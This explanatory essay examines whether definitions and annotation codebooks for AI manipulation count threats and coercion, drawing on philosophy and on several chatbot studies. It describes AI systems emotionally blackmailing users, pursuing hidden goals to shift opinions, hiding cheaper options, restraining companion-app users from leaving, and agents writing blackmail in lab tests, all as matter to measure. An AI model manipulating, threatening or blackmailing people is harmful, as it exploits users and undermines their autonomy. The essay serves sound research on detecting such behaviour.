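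A common complaint about definitions with an "or" is that they don't explain why one word covers both halves. Klenk makes this complaint in *Interpersonal Manipulation* and adds that nobody has properly explained what "pressuring" is. Klenk gives an example of emotional blackmail in which Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. Klenk considers this a paradigm case of manipulation and argues that trickery can't explain it, because Mark isn't trying to give Carola a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

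Klenk's alternative is that manipulators are negligent, in that they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. This account fits chatbots fairly well, since a company could train one to send whatever keeps people subscribed without anyone intending to mislead or frighten users. Its implications for robbers are less clear. A robber also chooses the gun because it works, but wants the victim to understand the reason for handing over the wallet.

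#### Greenspan and Handelman

In *The Problem with Manipulation* (2003), Greenspan explains how pressure and concealment can depend on each other. A psychology class conditions its behaviourist professor to leave his favourite corner of the room by looking attentive only when he moves away from it. In effect, the students threaten him with their boredom. The threat works partly because he doesn't know they planned it, and their boredom would bother him much less if he did. Greenspan thinks that many manipulative tactics carry an implicit threat of emotional discomfort, which people overestimate because they don't see that someone has staged it.

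The cold chatbot fits this well. The lonely user may take its coldness as rejection by a friend. It would probably hurt less if they saw it as a retention message that the company sends to everyone who tries to leave the paid plan. On Greenspan's account, a list of tactics should therefore cover threats that gain force from a disguise. However, Greenspan allows that some manipulation has no such disguise, and attributes the wrong to unfair terms of social exchange instead. People reasonably let others' reactions influence them, and a manipulator exploits this to gain more than a fair share of control over someone's choice, which Greenspan compares to price-fixing.

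Sapir Handelman describes the mixture using several scales. A message could be scored on how far it moves from rational persuasion toward coercion, and how far toward outright lying. Handelman adds a third scale for how much control the influencer has. The cold chatbot might then score moderate on pressure, low or moderate on deception depending on whether it claims to have feelings, and high on control if the user has nobody else. Annotators using a codebook based on this model would give scores instead of ticking boxes. Cohen objects that the codebook would still have to define which combinations of scores count as manipulation, and whether one of the scores can be zero.

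#### Noggle's Mistake Account

Robert Noggle has made the most developed attempt at a single explanation of manipulation. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), and more fully in a 2025 book, he argues that manipulators try to get people to make a mistake. Trickery gets them to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. Manipulative pressure gets them to act *akratically*, or from weakness of will, which means choosing what they themselves judge to be the worse option.

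According to this argument, a large enough reward or penalty makes compliance the best option, so a person who complies has made no mistake. Manipulative pressure is weaker, so refusing is still the better option and the target gives in only by overreacting to the pressure.

Suppose the lonely user, thinking calmly, would pay up to $4 a month to avoid the chatbot's coldness. If avoiding it is all they would get from the $10 plan, they should switch. If they keep paying because they can't face the cold replies, they have acted against their better judgment and the company has manipulated them. But if avoiding the coldness is really worth $15 a month to them, staying is sensible, and on Noggle's account the company has not used manipulative pressure. Contrary to what many people would expect, the more the chatbot's warmth matters to someone, the harder it is to call a threat to withdraw it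 manipulative.

Cohen's objections are of this kind. In a case borrowed from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, you don't want to go on a family camping trip. While you discuss it, your partner calls out to ask the children who wants to go, and they cheer. You correctly judge that going is now better than disappointing them. Your partner has manipulated you, but you haven't made a mistake. In another case, a friend rushes and pesters someone who can't make decisions, until that person shouts that they will take the option everyone, including them, knows is best. This choice also involves pressure but no weakness of will.

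Noggle could reply that the partner in the first case has manipulated the situation, as Smith did at the clinic, and that this may be a separate phenomenon. But emotional blackmail also changes the situation, by adding a new bad consequence to refusal, so it might fall outside the part of the theory that Noggle designed for it. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about weakness of will is convincing.

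The Mistake Account also raises the problem of irresistibility again. According to *What is the Difference between Weakness of Will and Compulsion?*, the orthodox view is that a weak-willed person could have resisted the desire they acted on and a compelled person could not. In Frankfurt's example, someone yields to the threat of a bee sting against their own better judgment. On the orthodox view, this could be weakness of will or compulsion, depending on how strong their terror was. Applying Noggle's account to a user who gave in would therefore require knowing what they judged best and whether they could have acted on it. A list of tactics could at most identify the kinds of pressure that tend to produce such mistakes.

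### Views without a sharp line

Felicia Ackerman thinks the search for a common element fails because the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". Several features make people more inclined to use the word, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, unethical conduct and playing on non-rational impulses, but no single feature is necessary or sufficient.

Cohen develops this into a theory in which manipulation is a *cluster concept*, meaning that influences count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples, in which one person seems to operate another like a machine. The relevant features include getting into the target's head, exploiting their vulnerabilities, hiding what is going on, having effects the target doesn't want and departing from what people would expect in the situation. Cohen also doesn't think manipulation is typically bad, so classifying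 an influence as manipulation would not by itself be a criticism.

Emotional blackmail has many of these features but is usually quite open. The message to the lonely user plays on their attachment, exploits their isolation and is not how people expect software to treat them. The indifferent user gets the same message but has no attachment to exploit, so that case resembles the clear cases less. The budgeting app's threat to reveal a user's spending is unwelcome and unexpected, but the company needs little insight into the user to make it, and Cohen observes that people can coerce others almost mindlessly. That puts the threat further from the clear cases of manipulation but doesn't rule it out.

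On either view, a list of tactics is a collection of clearer and less clear examples, and whoever writes the codebook has to choose a cut-off. Two careful annotators might disagree about the cold chatbot without either misunderstanding anything. For the same reason, Cohen expects readers to disagree with some of the book's examples. More detailed instructions could make annotators agree more often, but partly by settling a question that the ordinary meaning of "manipulation" leaves open.

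Barnhill's advice to identify the troubling feature of an influence avoids some of this difficulty. With the doctor, that feature might be that the patient takes a drug to manage someone else's mood. With the chatbot, it might be that the company created a penalty and charges the user to avoid it, or that the company used what it knew about the user's loneliness. Annotators could separately record a promise of worse treatment if the user refuses and a mention of the user's isolation, since both are visible in the text, without deciding whether the message was manipulation or coercion. But the study couldn't report a manipulation rate until someone decided which of those features should count towards it.

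## Why do some definitions of AI manipulation leave coercion out?

AI researchers who leave coercion out of manipulation have done so for a conceptual reason, a practical reason or both. The conceptual reason, which comes from philosophy, is that coercion openly changes people's options, while manipulation covertly interferes with how they choose. The practical reason was that AI systems couldn't yet coerce people much. That made some sense for chatbots with no access to anything outside the conversation, but it is a much weaker reason now that some AI systems have such access.

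### A definition that let threats in

Some early AI work counted threats as manipulation. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) discussed AI systems that can act only by producing text. Their examples of manipulation include charm, guilt trips, gaslighting, and a system's threat to stop interacting with someone unless they do what it wants. They considered treating manipulation as trickery, but found this too narrow because it misses charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail.

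On the definition they settled on, a system's message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, for at least one of these reasons:

- the message bypassed their rational deliberation;
- they adopted a faulty mental state, such as a false belief;
- they were under pressure, because the system would impose a cost on them for not doing what it said.

"Benefit" here means that the system does better on its objective, whatever that is. If the budgeting app's developers trained its chatbot to retain subscribers, and the chatbot keeps a user by threatening to expose their spending, it has manipulated them. A bluff also counts, because the user believes something false even if they face no real loss. However, the definition gives no baseline for distinguishing a threat from an ordinary term of sale. If the chatbot and the company count as one party, even the true statement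 that bank imports will stop describes a loss for not doing what the company wants.

Kenton and colleagues accepted that their definition was very broad. It even covers jokes that briefly plant a false belief before the punchline. They thought people concerned with safety should want to know about all these behaviours, including the harmless ones. Such a broad definition is reasonable for listing what could go wrong, but much less useful for publishing a manipulation rate.

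### Covertness as the dividing line

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, moved closer to the philosophers' distinction. They were interested in manipulation that nobody designed, such as a recommender system learning that angry posts keep people scrolling. They proposed four axes along which definitions of AI manipulation can differ:

- **Incentives:** whether changing people's behaviour or mental states earns the system more reward in training.
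- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective, and not just by chance.
- **Covertness:** how far the person is unaware of the way the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** whether the influence leaves the person worse off, which is hard to judge because people's preferences also change without any AI system.

Carroll and colleagues didn't combine these into a final definition, but they thought manipulation probably requires covertness. They say that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

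This rule classifies the app's blackmail as coercion, as most philosophers would. But suppose a user sees through the guilt trip about the hard-working team, resents it and stays anyway because they feel bad. The rule seems to classify this as coercion too, because the user was aware of the influence and didn't welcome it, even though nothing stopped them from cancelling. Elsewhere in the paper, Carroll and colleagues use Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which the guilt trip doesn't meet because the user still has an acceptable alternative. An annotator would therefore classify the guilt trip differently depending on which part of the paper they followed.

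### Coercion without a threat

Carroll and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could coerce people without threatening them. If someone relies on a search engine or recommender to learn what is available, the system could exert coercive power by hiding some results to serve its own objectives.

Suppose a passenger can book a ferry home from an island only through an AI assistant, and the assistant shows only the most expensive sailing. The passenger books it. They reasoned well about what they were shown, and nobody threatened them, but the assistant left them only one acceptable choice.

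This case is hard to classify because the passenger doesn't know about the cheaper sailings, and covert influence was supposed to be a sign of manipulation. It also matters how much the passenger depends on the assistant. If they could have phoned the ferry company, the cheaper sailings were still open to them, and the assistant mainly misled them about what was available. If the assistant controls every ticket, they had no other option. As with bluffs, whether this is coercion depends on whether coercion has to restrict people's real options or only the ones they think they have. On Nozick's definition, neither version is coercion, because the assistant never says what it will do if the passenger refuses.

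London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, provide a way to describe lost options without asking whether anyone noticed. They treat coercion, deception, exploitation and domination as separate ways in which AI systems can wrong people, and they propose conditions that any morally permissible interaction must meet. One of these compares the ways of living open to a person before the interaction, *Q*, with those open afterwards, *Q′*. Let *M(Q, v)* be the ways of living in *Q* that best fit the person's own values, *v*. The interaction is permissible only if:

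∀*b* ∈ *M(Q, v)*, ∃*b′* ∈ *Q′* such that *v(b′)* ⪰ *v(b)*

In other words, for each of the lives that suited the person best before, there must still be one available that is at least as good by their own values. A job site can hide a vacancy the person would never have wanted and still pass this test, but it fails if it hides the only nursing job in town from someone whose ambition is to nurse there and who can't find the job any other way.

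An interaction that fails the test isn't necessarily coercive, since a deception that deprived the person of the same job would also fail. But the test does identify a harm that a codebook for dialogue would probably miss, because annotators label what a chatbot says, and when a search result is missing there is no sentence to label.

### When coercion by AI was "largely hypothetical"

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons for setting coercion aside. It separates coercion and exploitation from persuasion, which includes manipulation. Coercion uses overt methods, while manipulation relies on covert ones. The paper also describes AI systems' coercive and exploitative capabilities as "largely hypothetical", whereas there was already evidence that AI could persuade people.

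This second reason depends on what AI systems could do in 2024, so unlike the first, it can become outdated. It was also much stronger for physical coercion than for threats. El-Sayed and colleagues noted that AI systems couldn't use violence and that progress in robotics might change this. But a verbal threat can work if the reader believes it, and any chatbot can carry out a threat to stop replying. It would be hard to call coercive capabilities largely hypothetical now, because AI agents have since written blackmail messages in laboratory tests, and an agent with access to someone's email may be able to carry out its threats.

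Even in 2024, the paper excluded only exploitation and physical coercion, and it listed "threats" among its seven manipulative strategies. It defined threats as expressing an intention to cause harm, loss or punishment, or to withhold benefits. Its example, which Kenton and colleagues also used, was a system that ends the interaction if the person doesn't comply.

This doesn't fit well with the claim that manipulation is covert. A better explanation is that the paper also separates persuasion from coercion by strength. It says people can, at least in theory, resist persuasion, while coercion offers them "irresistible incentives". A chatbot's threat to stop replying would then count as manipulation because most people could ignore it. But the paper's definition also requires manipulative outputs to exploit cognitive biases or misrepresent information, and a sincere threat may do neither.

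### Google DeepMind's 2026 study

Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2024 paper, kept the conceptual distinction in their March 2026 study of harmful manipulation. They define manipulation as influencing someone's decision by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They treat coercion as a related but distinct concept that involves "forced restriction of the decision-making space". Their distinction is close to Raz's.

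The study consisted of nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or how they would split money between two funds. About a third then read cards that mostly favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of shifting their opinion in a particular direction. For half of these participants, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative cues, and for the other half they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

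Participants then gave their opinion again and chose whether to act on it. They could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser, and could also give up or stake some of their bonus payment. At the end, the researchers explained that the charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious.

The results below are odds ratios relative to reading the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model told to use manipulative cues, and the second is for the model given only a hidden goal. In finance, for example, 327 people whose model used manipulative cues switched to the side it favoured and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. Among those who read the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44.

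| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Strengthened an existing view | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where neither version made people clearly more willing to act than the cards did. Results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two.

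The researchers measured manipulative cues only in the public policy conversations. The version of the model told to use them did so in more than three times as many responses as the other version, yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views. The model may have turned to fear when participants were already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear backfires. The results do show that the number of manipulative messages can be a poor guide to their effect. The same could be true of threats, which might be rare but very effective.

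### Do fear appeals let threats back in?

Akbulut and colleagues chose their eight cues from the 2024 paper with the help of outside experts. The cues are appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, doubt in one's environment, doubt in one's perception, false promises, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. Six of the seven manipulative strategies in the 2024 paper have a clear counterpart among these cues, and the seventh, threats, has none. Gaslighting, for example, falls under doubt in one's perception, and scapegoating falls under othering and maligning.

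A threat could still count as an appeal to fear, which the study defines as stirring up excessive negative emotions "by exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones". If the budgeting app is bluffing about contacting the user's partner, it has fabricated a danger, so the message fits the definition. If the company will send the spending history, the danger is neither fabricated nor exaggerated. Read strictly, the definition therefore covers only the empty threat, even though the sincere one is probably more harmful.

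These definitions are more likely to include milder intimidation. A remark that partners are often shocked by each other's spending could count as an appeal to fear if it exaggerates a real danger, and the cold chatbot might count as an appeal to guilt if it says the user is hurting it. But these messages would be counted under fear or guilt, and the totals wouldn't show how many were threats.

In practice, the outcome depends on the AI judge that labelled the responses. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a harder set made up mostly of borderline cases. On a small sample of the harder cases, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.15 between experts and the judge, and slightly below zero between experts and laypeople. Labels are likely to vary on borderline cases such as a threat that might or might not be an appeal to fear.

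The omission probably made little difference to this study, because a model arguing with a stranger about rail funding has little to threaten them with. It would matter more if other researchers used the same eight cues to test companion chatbots, or agents that can read people's private messages.

### Hidden incentives in PUPPET

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) introduced PUPPET, the taxonomy with 17 manipulative tactics. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in people's beliefs, desires or emotions. The hidden part is typically the system's objective, such as selling something or making the user more dependent on the system, so a system can use quite an open tactic for a concealed purpose. An influence doesn't need every feature in the paper's framework to count as manipulation.

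Two of the tactics have "threat" in their names, but neither is a threat in the usual sense. In the example of "Fear / Threat", the chatbot tells the user that they could lose everything they have worked for if they don't act now. This is a warning, true or false, because the chatbot doesn't say it will cause the loss. In "Peer / Status Threat", the chatbot tells users that other people will judge them. The app's blackmail might fit the description of "Fear / Threat", which covers highlighting any negative outcome to cause fear, but the label wouldn't show who would cause the outcome.

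Shen and colleagues tested the framework on 1,035 people in the US and UK, who asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as loneliness and investing. The model had a hidden incentive that was bad for the user in some conversations, one meant to benefit the user in others, and none in the rest. A harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief.

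The researchers avoided explicit threats and severe coercion to protect participants, and acknowledged that their data might therefore understate manipulation where more is at stake. Protecting participants is a third reason for leaving coercion out, and unlike the claim about capabilities, it will still apply as AI systems improve. But it only justifies keeping threats out of experiments, and doesn't help us classify a threat that occurs in a real conversation.

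Their main measure, how far people's beliefs had changed, would also work poorly for threats, because someone who gives in to blackmail may think exactly what they thought before. A user who keeps paying for the budgeting app to protect their privacy hasn't come to believe that the app is worth the money. Akbulut and colleagues also recorded some behaviour, which would be more informative.

### A clearer measure with a gap

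Leaving coercion out makes a manipulation rate easier to interpret. If the rate includes only influences that interfere with reasoning, a rise suggests that a model is doing more of one fairly specific thing. Manipulation and coercion may also need different remedies. Telling users that a chatbot earns commission on renewals could weaken a hidden sales pitch, but telling blackmail victims that they are being pressured doesn't help them. Deleting the spending data or preventing the chatbot from sending it would work better.

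These are good reasons to measure coercion separately, but they don't justify leaving it unmeasured. Suppose a developer tests its model for manipulation using the eight cues and for deception by looking for false statements. Both tests could miss a sincere blackmail threat, because it is open and true. The developer might then report that the model is neither manipulative nor deceptive, and many readers would assume this ruled out blackmail. Such mistakes matter more now that some companies' risk policies include thresholds for harmful manipulation.

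Researchers could keep their definition and still record threats by having the same AI judge flag them under a separate label. They wouldn't need to threaten real people to collect examples. Akbulut and colleagues also ran conversations with simulated participants, partly because this let them instruct the model to behave more adversarially than would be acceptable with people. A similar set-up could show how often a model makes threats, though not how often real people would give in to them.

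## Which chatbot codebooks count threats as manipulation, and what did they find?

Several research groups have published lists of manipulative tactics with at least one label that covers threats. None of these labels covers all threats and nothing else. Most apply to hints or emotional blackmail, and some also apply to guilt trips or hard selling, so the results don't directly show how often chatbots threaten people.

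The oldest of these lists comes from *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), for which students labelled 4,000 exchanges between film characters. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, a test in which one AI model tries to persuade another. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), people judged conversations that AI models had written. The CogManip benchmark and the study of how companion apps respond to goodbyes also each have a relevant label. So does *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), which catalogues 37 tactics for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights organisation.

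| Work | Source of the list | Label | What the label covers | Who annotated | Result for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | George Simon's book *In Sheep's Clothing* | Intimidation | Veiled threats that put someone on the defensive | 17 students, three per dialogue | GPT-4 Turbo found 86% of cases, but 52% of its intimidation labels were wrong |
| Liu and colleagues | A 1995 article by Anthony Pratkanis | Pressure and Coercion | Direct pressure, manipulation or threats that force an uncomfortable decision | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with human checks | For most models, neither among the most used nor the least used tactics |
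| Contro and colleagues | Noggle's encyclopedia entry | Emotional Blackmail | Threatened interpersonal costs, such as sulking or withdrawn friendship | Seven people | Annotators saw it in 61% of the conversations meant to contain it |
| Yue and colleagues | Earlier AI research | Emotional Blackmail | Threats, in the definition; mostly guilt, in the scoring rule | GPT-4o, plus 14 people for a sample | Average score below 1 out of 10 |
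| *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* | Real replies from companion apps | Physical or Coercive Restraint | Language implying that the user can't leave without permission | Two of the researchers | About 50 of 1,000 replies |
| Joshi and colleagues | Published lists of dark patterns | Incentivized and Coercive Monetization | Pressured selling and other sales tactics | Nobody, as it is a literature review | No rate |

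The last column mixes several kinds of measurement, so it can't rank the labels by how common they are.

### Where the lists came from

Most of these researchers adopted lists that already included threats, rather than arguing that threats are a kind of manipulation. Simon's book is about understanding and dealing with manipulative people, who may well use threats. Readers who have to deal with such people will want to know about that, whether or not philosophers count threats as manipulation.

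Contro and colleagues took seven tactics from Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They wanted names that the public would understand, and thought "peer pressure" more familiar than some of Simon's terms, such as "rationalisation". They also wanted tactics that are hard to justify anywhere in society. These are sensible criteria for choosing what to monitor, but they don't distinguish manipulation from other wrongs, since armed robbery also meets both. They acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on a definition of manipulation and that other lists were available.

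PersuSafety uses a wider category, "unethical persuasion", for its 15 tactics, which Liu and colleagues adapted partly from an article on how to sell a pseudoscience. That category can include threats without treating them as a kind of manipulation, and one of its four groups of tactics is "coercive control", separate from "emotional manipulation". But its definition of Pressure and Coercion includes both, as "direct pressure, manipulation, or even threats".

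CogManip cites PersuSafety for its definition of emotional blackmail, but PersuSafety has no label with that name. The closest matches are "Pressure and Coercion", "Guilt Tripping", and "Fear-mongering", and CogManip's label seems to combine parts of all three. A chatbot that threatens to turn cold and one that makes the user feel guilty therefore get different labels in PersuSafety but could get the same label in CogManip.

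Only the farewell study built its categories from what chatbots had said. The researchers read companion apps' replies to goodbyes and then agreed on six types. One type is restraint, which they included because some apps produced such messages, whether or not any theory of manipulation would include them.

### Covert manipulation and open threats

CogManip defines manipulation as covert influence, yet it counts emotional blackmail, which is usually open. The purpose of the blackmail may still be hidden, as in PUPPET, because each model receives a secret goal that it must not mention. But every dialogue in the benchmark involves a secret goal, so the secrecy can't explain why only some tactics count as manipulation.

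The film study has a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues describe manipulation as more insidious than open verbal abuse. Their intimidation label fits that description because it covers only veiled threats, which a speaker can deny having made. But their formal definition of manipulation is much wider. It covers any use of language to influence or control someone's psychological state or perception for the speaker's benefit, which would probably include a robber's demand for a wallet.

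Joshi and colleagues avoid the difficulty by not requiring anything to be hidden. They define "dark patterns" as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. They say such designs can work on people who are aware of them, so open pressure easily fits the definition.

### CogManip's definition and its scoring rule

CogManip defines emotional blackmail in terms of threats and fear, but its scoring rule covers pressuring people "through guilt or moral burden", for example by implying that refusal would harm their family or waste a team's efforts. The rule lists fear among the feelings the chatbot may exploit, but doesn't mention threats.

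The budgeting app's guilt trip fits the scoring rule very well but not the definition, because the chatbot hasn't threatened to do anything. The cold chatbot meets the definition, but it meets the scoring rule only if the annotator thinks the coldness is meant to make the user feel guilty.

The rule also includes statements that are closer to warnings. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a secure job, and it replies that their children will suffer if they do. This isn't a threat, because the chatbot has no control over what happens to the children, though it may well be manipulative if it is exaggerated.

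The AI judge received the definition, the rule, and an instruction not to give zeros lightly, on the grounds that even one extra sentence of empathy could be covert manipulation. A low but positive score for emotional blackmail could therefore come from a mild guilt trip in a conversation without a threat.

Some threats could also receive points under a second label. CogManip's "Bluffing" covers exaggerating one's leverage to create a false deterrent, so the judge could score the budgeting app's empty threat as both bluffing and emotional blackmail.

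### Film characters

Manipulation is fairly rare in film scripts, so Wang and colleagues filtered the scripts before annotation, partly with a trained classifier and partly by searching for 175 phrases that manipulative people often use. These include "watch your step" and "know your place", both of which can be veiled threats. The paper charts how often each technique occurs but gives no exact figure for intimidation. Such a figure would be of limited use anyway, because it would depend on the search phrases as well as the films.

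Three students read each dialogue and could each choose up to three techniques. A technique became a final label if at least two students chose it. Of the 2,818 dialogues that most annotators considered manipulative, 664 ended up with no technique label. The students agreed moderately well on whether a dialogue was manipulative (a chance-corrected score of 0.596), but they seem to have found it harder to identify the techniques used.

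The researchers then gave two AI models the definitions and asked them to name the techniques. GPT-4 Turbo found 86% of the dialogues labelled as intimidation, and was right in 48% of the cases where it used the label. On the usual score that combines these two figures, intimidation ranked first among the 11 techniques for both GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B. This may be partly because intimidation was common in the data, and a common label is easier to get right. These are old models, but the result suggests that veiled threats between film characters are not unusually hard to recognise.

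GPT-4 Turbo also called 312 of 899 non-manipulative dialogues manipulative. The researchers noticed that earlier GPT models tended to make this mistake when characters swore or were otherwise abusive. An open threat is often abusive too, so a model that labels one as manipulation may be reacting to its hostility.

### Conversations written to contain blackmail

Contro and colleagues created their dataset by instructing models to manipulate. Each prompt contained a scenario, a set of possible outcomes, the outcome to aim for and the definition of one tactic. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B then wrote both sides of the conversation. In one scenario, an assistant that helps families through airport security tries to sell them a fast pass.

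Seven people judged the conversations after passing a test that required them to match every tactic to its definition. They found manipulation in 84% of the conversations that were meant to contain it and 10% of those written to be helpful. When the prompt asked for persuasion without naming a tactic, they still found manipulation in 75%. The most common tactics in these conversations were gaslighting (56%), fear enhancement (27%) and guilt-tripping (26%), so emotional blackmail appeared in at most about a quarter of them.

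Of the tactics that models were told to use, annotators recognised emotional blackmail least often. They saw it in 61% of the conversations where a model had been told to use it, compared with 92% for gaslighting. Annotators may have overlooked it, but the models may also have failed to write it. An airport assistant, for example, has no friendship with a hurried family that it could threaten to end, so a model playing that role might easily write a guilt trip instead. The scenarios were about consumer choices, personal and career decisions, referendums and controversial opinions, not companion apps, where emotional blackmail would have fitted more naturally.

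The annotators also disagreed about the emotional blackmail label. On 100 conversations that three people each judged, chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24 by Krippendorff's alpha but 0.76 by Gwet's AC1, largely because the two measures treat rare labels differently. Alpha was much higher for peer pressure (0.59) and about the same for guilt-tripping (0.23).

AI models also had trouble identifying emotional blackmail. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 49% of the conversations that people had labelled as emotional blackmail, and 47% of those it flagged had that label. This was its worst result for any of the seven tactics. For manipulation in general, the figures were 96% and 87%. A company that used such a model to monitor its chatbot would usually detect manipulative conversations but would often fail to identify emotional blackmail correctly.

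This is nearly the opposite of the film result, where the threat label was the easiest to recognise. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and data. But it makes sense that a threat is easier to recognise when one character could hurt another than when a shopping assistant hints at being disappointed.

### A rare tactic with a strong correlation

Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each, producing 13,000 dialogues. In each one, the tested model received a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. A second copy of GPT-4o read the model's private reasoning as well as its replies and scored each tactic from 0 to 10.

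Emotional blackmail averaged less than 1 point, while the three most common tactics averaged more than 3. An average this low could come from a few severe cases or many mild ones. Since the label also covers guilt trips, threats alone presumably averaged lower still.

The judge also rated how well the simulated user resisted, from 0 for giving in completely to 1 for full independence. Users tended to resist less where models used more emotional blackmail, which had the strongest correlation with this rating of any tactic (−0.811).

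This correlation may not show that emotional blackmail is unusually powerful. It uses 65 averages, one for each model in each of five types of scenario, rather than individual dialogues. Models that use a lot of emotional blackmail may also use a lot of other tactics, and the total manipulation score had an even stronger correlation with resistance, at about −0.89. The same judge also produced both ratings in one pass, so a user giving in may have made it more likely to label what came before as emotional blackmail. The simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the chatbot hit one of their weaknesses, so some of the effect was built into the experiment.

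A strong correlation can also come with a small effect. Each extra point of emotional blackmail was associated with a fall of about 0.06 in resistance. The fall was about twice as large for pretending to concede a minor issue or for invoking false authority.

More importantly, the resistance rating was poorly suited to measuring threats, for much the same reason as PUPPET's measure of belief change. The judge's instructions were to count users as manipulated only if their understanding, perception of risk or way of deciding had changed. If the label had mostly captured threats that left people's thinking intact, the correlation would probably have been weaker. It was strong, plausibly because the label mostly captured guilt and other emotional pressure, as one would expect from the scoring rule.

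The researchers also changed the goals of two models. When they gave DeepSeek-V3.2 goals such as steering users towards a particular option or keeping them talking, its emotional blackmail score rose by 0.36 points. When they told it to be objective and respect users' autonomy, the score fell by 1.03. Its usual average must therefore have been above 1, which is higher than the average across all models. Users resisted GPT-5.4 about equally well whichever instructions it had.

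Human annotators checked some of the judge's work, and their standardised total scores had a correlation of 0.459 with the judge's, which gives some support for the totals. It doesn't show that people and the judge agreed about emotional blackmail, because quite different tactics could produce similar totals.

### Threats among other unethical tactics

In PersuSafety, eight models faced 472 tasks with harmful goals, such as financial scams, and four of them also faced 100 harmless ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the conversations for 15 tactics, marking each tactic 0 if absent, 1 if unclear or 2 if clearly present. Human checkers agreed with 92.6% of its assessments.

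For most models, deceptive information and manipulative emotional appeals were the most common tactics, while overwhelming people with information and cult-like methods were the least common. Pressure and Coercion fell in between. Even an exact score for this category wouldn't show how often the models made threats, because it also includes insistent pressure without any threat.

The set-up could have affected the score in either direction. According to the description of the relationship tasks, people manipulate those close to them "often through subtle implications rather than direct threats", which may have led to tasks with few open threats. But each persuader's prompt listed strategies the model could use, and some models may have applied pressure only because it was on the list.

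The models used more unethical tactics overall when they received a description of the target's vulnerabilities. With harmless goals, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for guilt-tripping rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Threats might also become more common, since a persuader has to know what someone fears losing before threatening to take it away.

### Messages that don't let the user leave

The farewell study's restraint category covers language that conveys, literally or metaphorically, that the user can't leave without the chatbot's permission. It accounted for about 5% of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used manipulative farewells. In one example, the chatbot writes that it grabs the user by the arm and tells them they aren't going.

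Within the role-play, the arm-grabbing message is closer to physical coercion than to a threat in the usual sense, because the chatbot doesn't say what will happen if the user leaves anyway. Outside the role-play, the user can just close the app. Some people still take the message as a threat. When the researchers sent it to participants who had just said goodbye to a chatbot, one replied "Are you threatening me?" Of the participants in this group whose further messages the researchers coded, 32.6% reacted negatively, a higher share than for any other tactic. Another 43.5% answered politely, and some offered to come back later.

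People who received the message sent 1.59 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye, although some of these were complaints. In a separate experiment, people who read the same exchange rated their intention to stop using such an app at 74 out of 100, against 46 for a neutral farewell. A company trying to retain users might therefore lose more from such messages than it gains.

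### "Coercive" selling without threats

Joshi and colleagues place pressured selling in a group called "Incentivized and Coercive Monetization", along with tactics such as teasers, bait-and-switch and unclear advertising. They also describe some ways of getting consent to data collection as coercive. Most of this wouldn't be coercion on Nozick's definition. A teaser doesn't make refusing worse than it was before, and a bait-and-switch works by deception. "Coercive" here seems to mean that the pressure is strong or unfair.

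404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* describes a companion app called Cute AI that asks users who are leaving to choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly". The second button pressures users by insulting them, but it doesn't threaten or penalise them. The word "coercive" in a heading doesn't reliably mean that a list of dark patterns includes threats, so anyone looking for them would have to read the definitions and examples.

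### Which threats the labels capture

The table shows which label in each of the four dialogue codebooks best fits each of the budgeting app's threats. It also includes the guilt trip for comparison. "The hint" is the remark that partners are often surprised by each other's spending.

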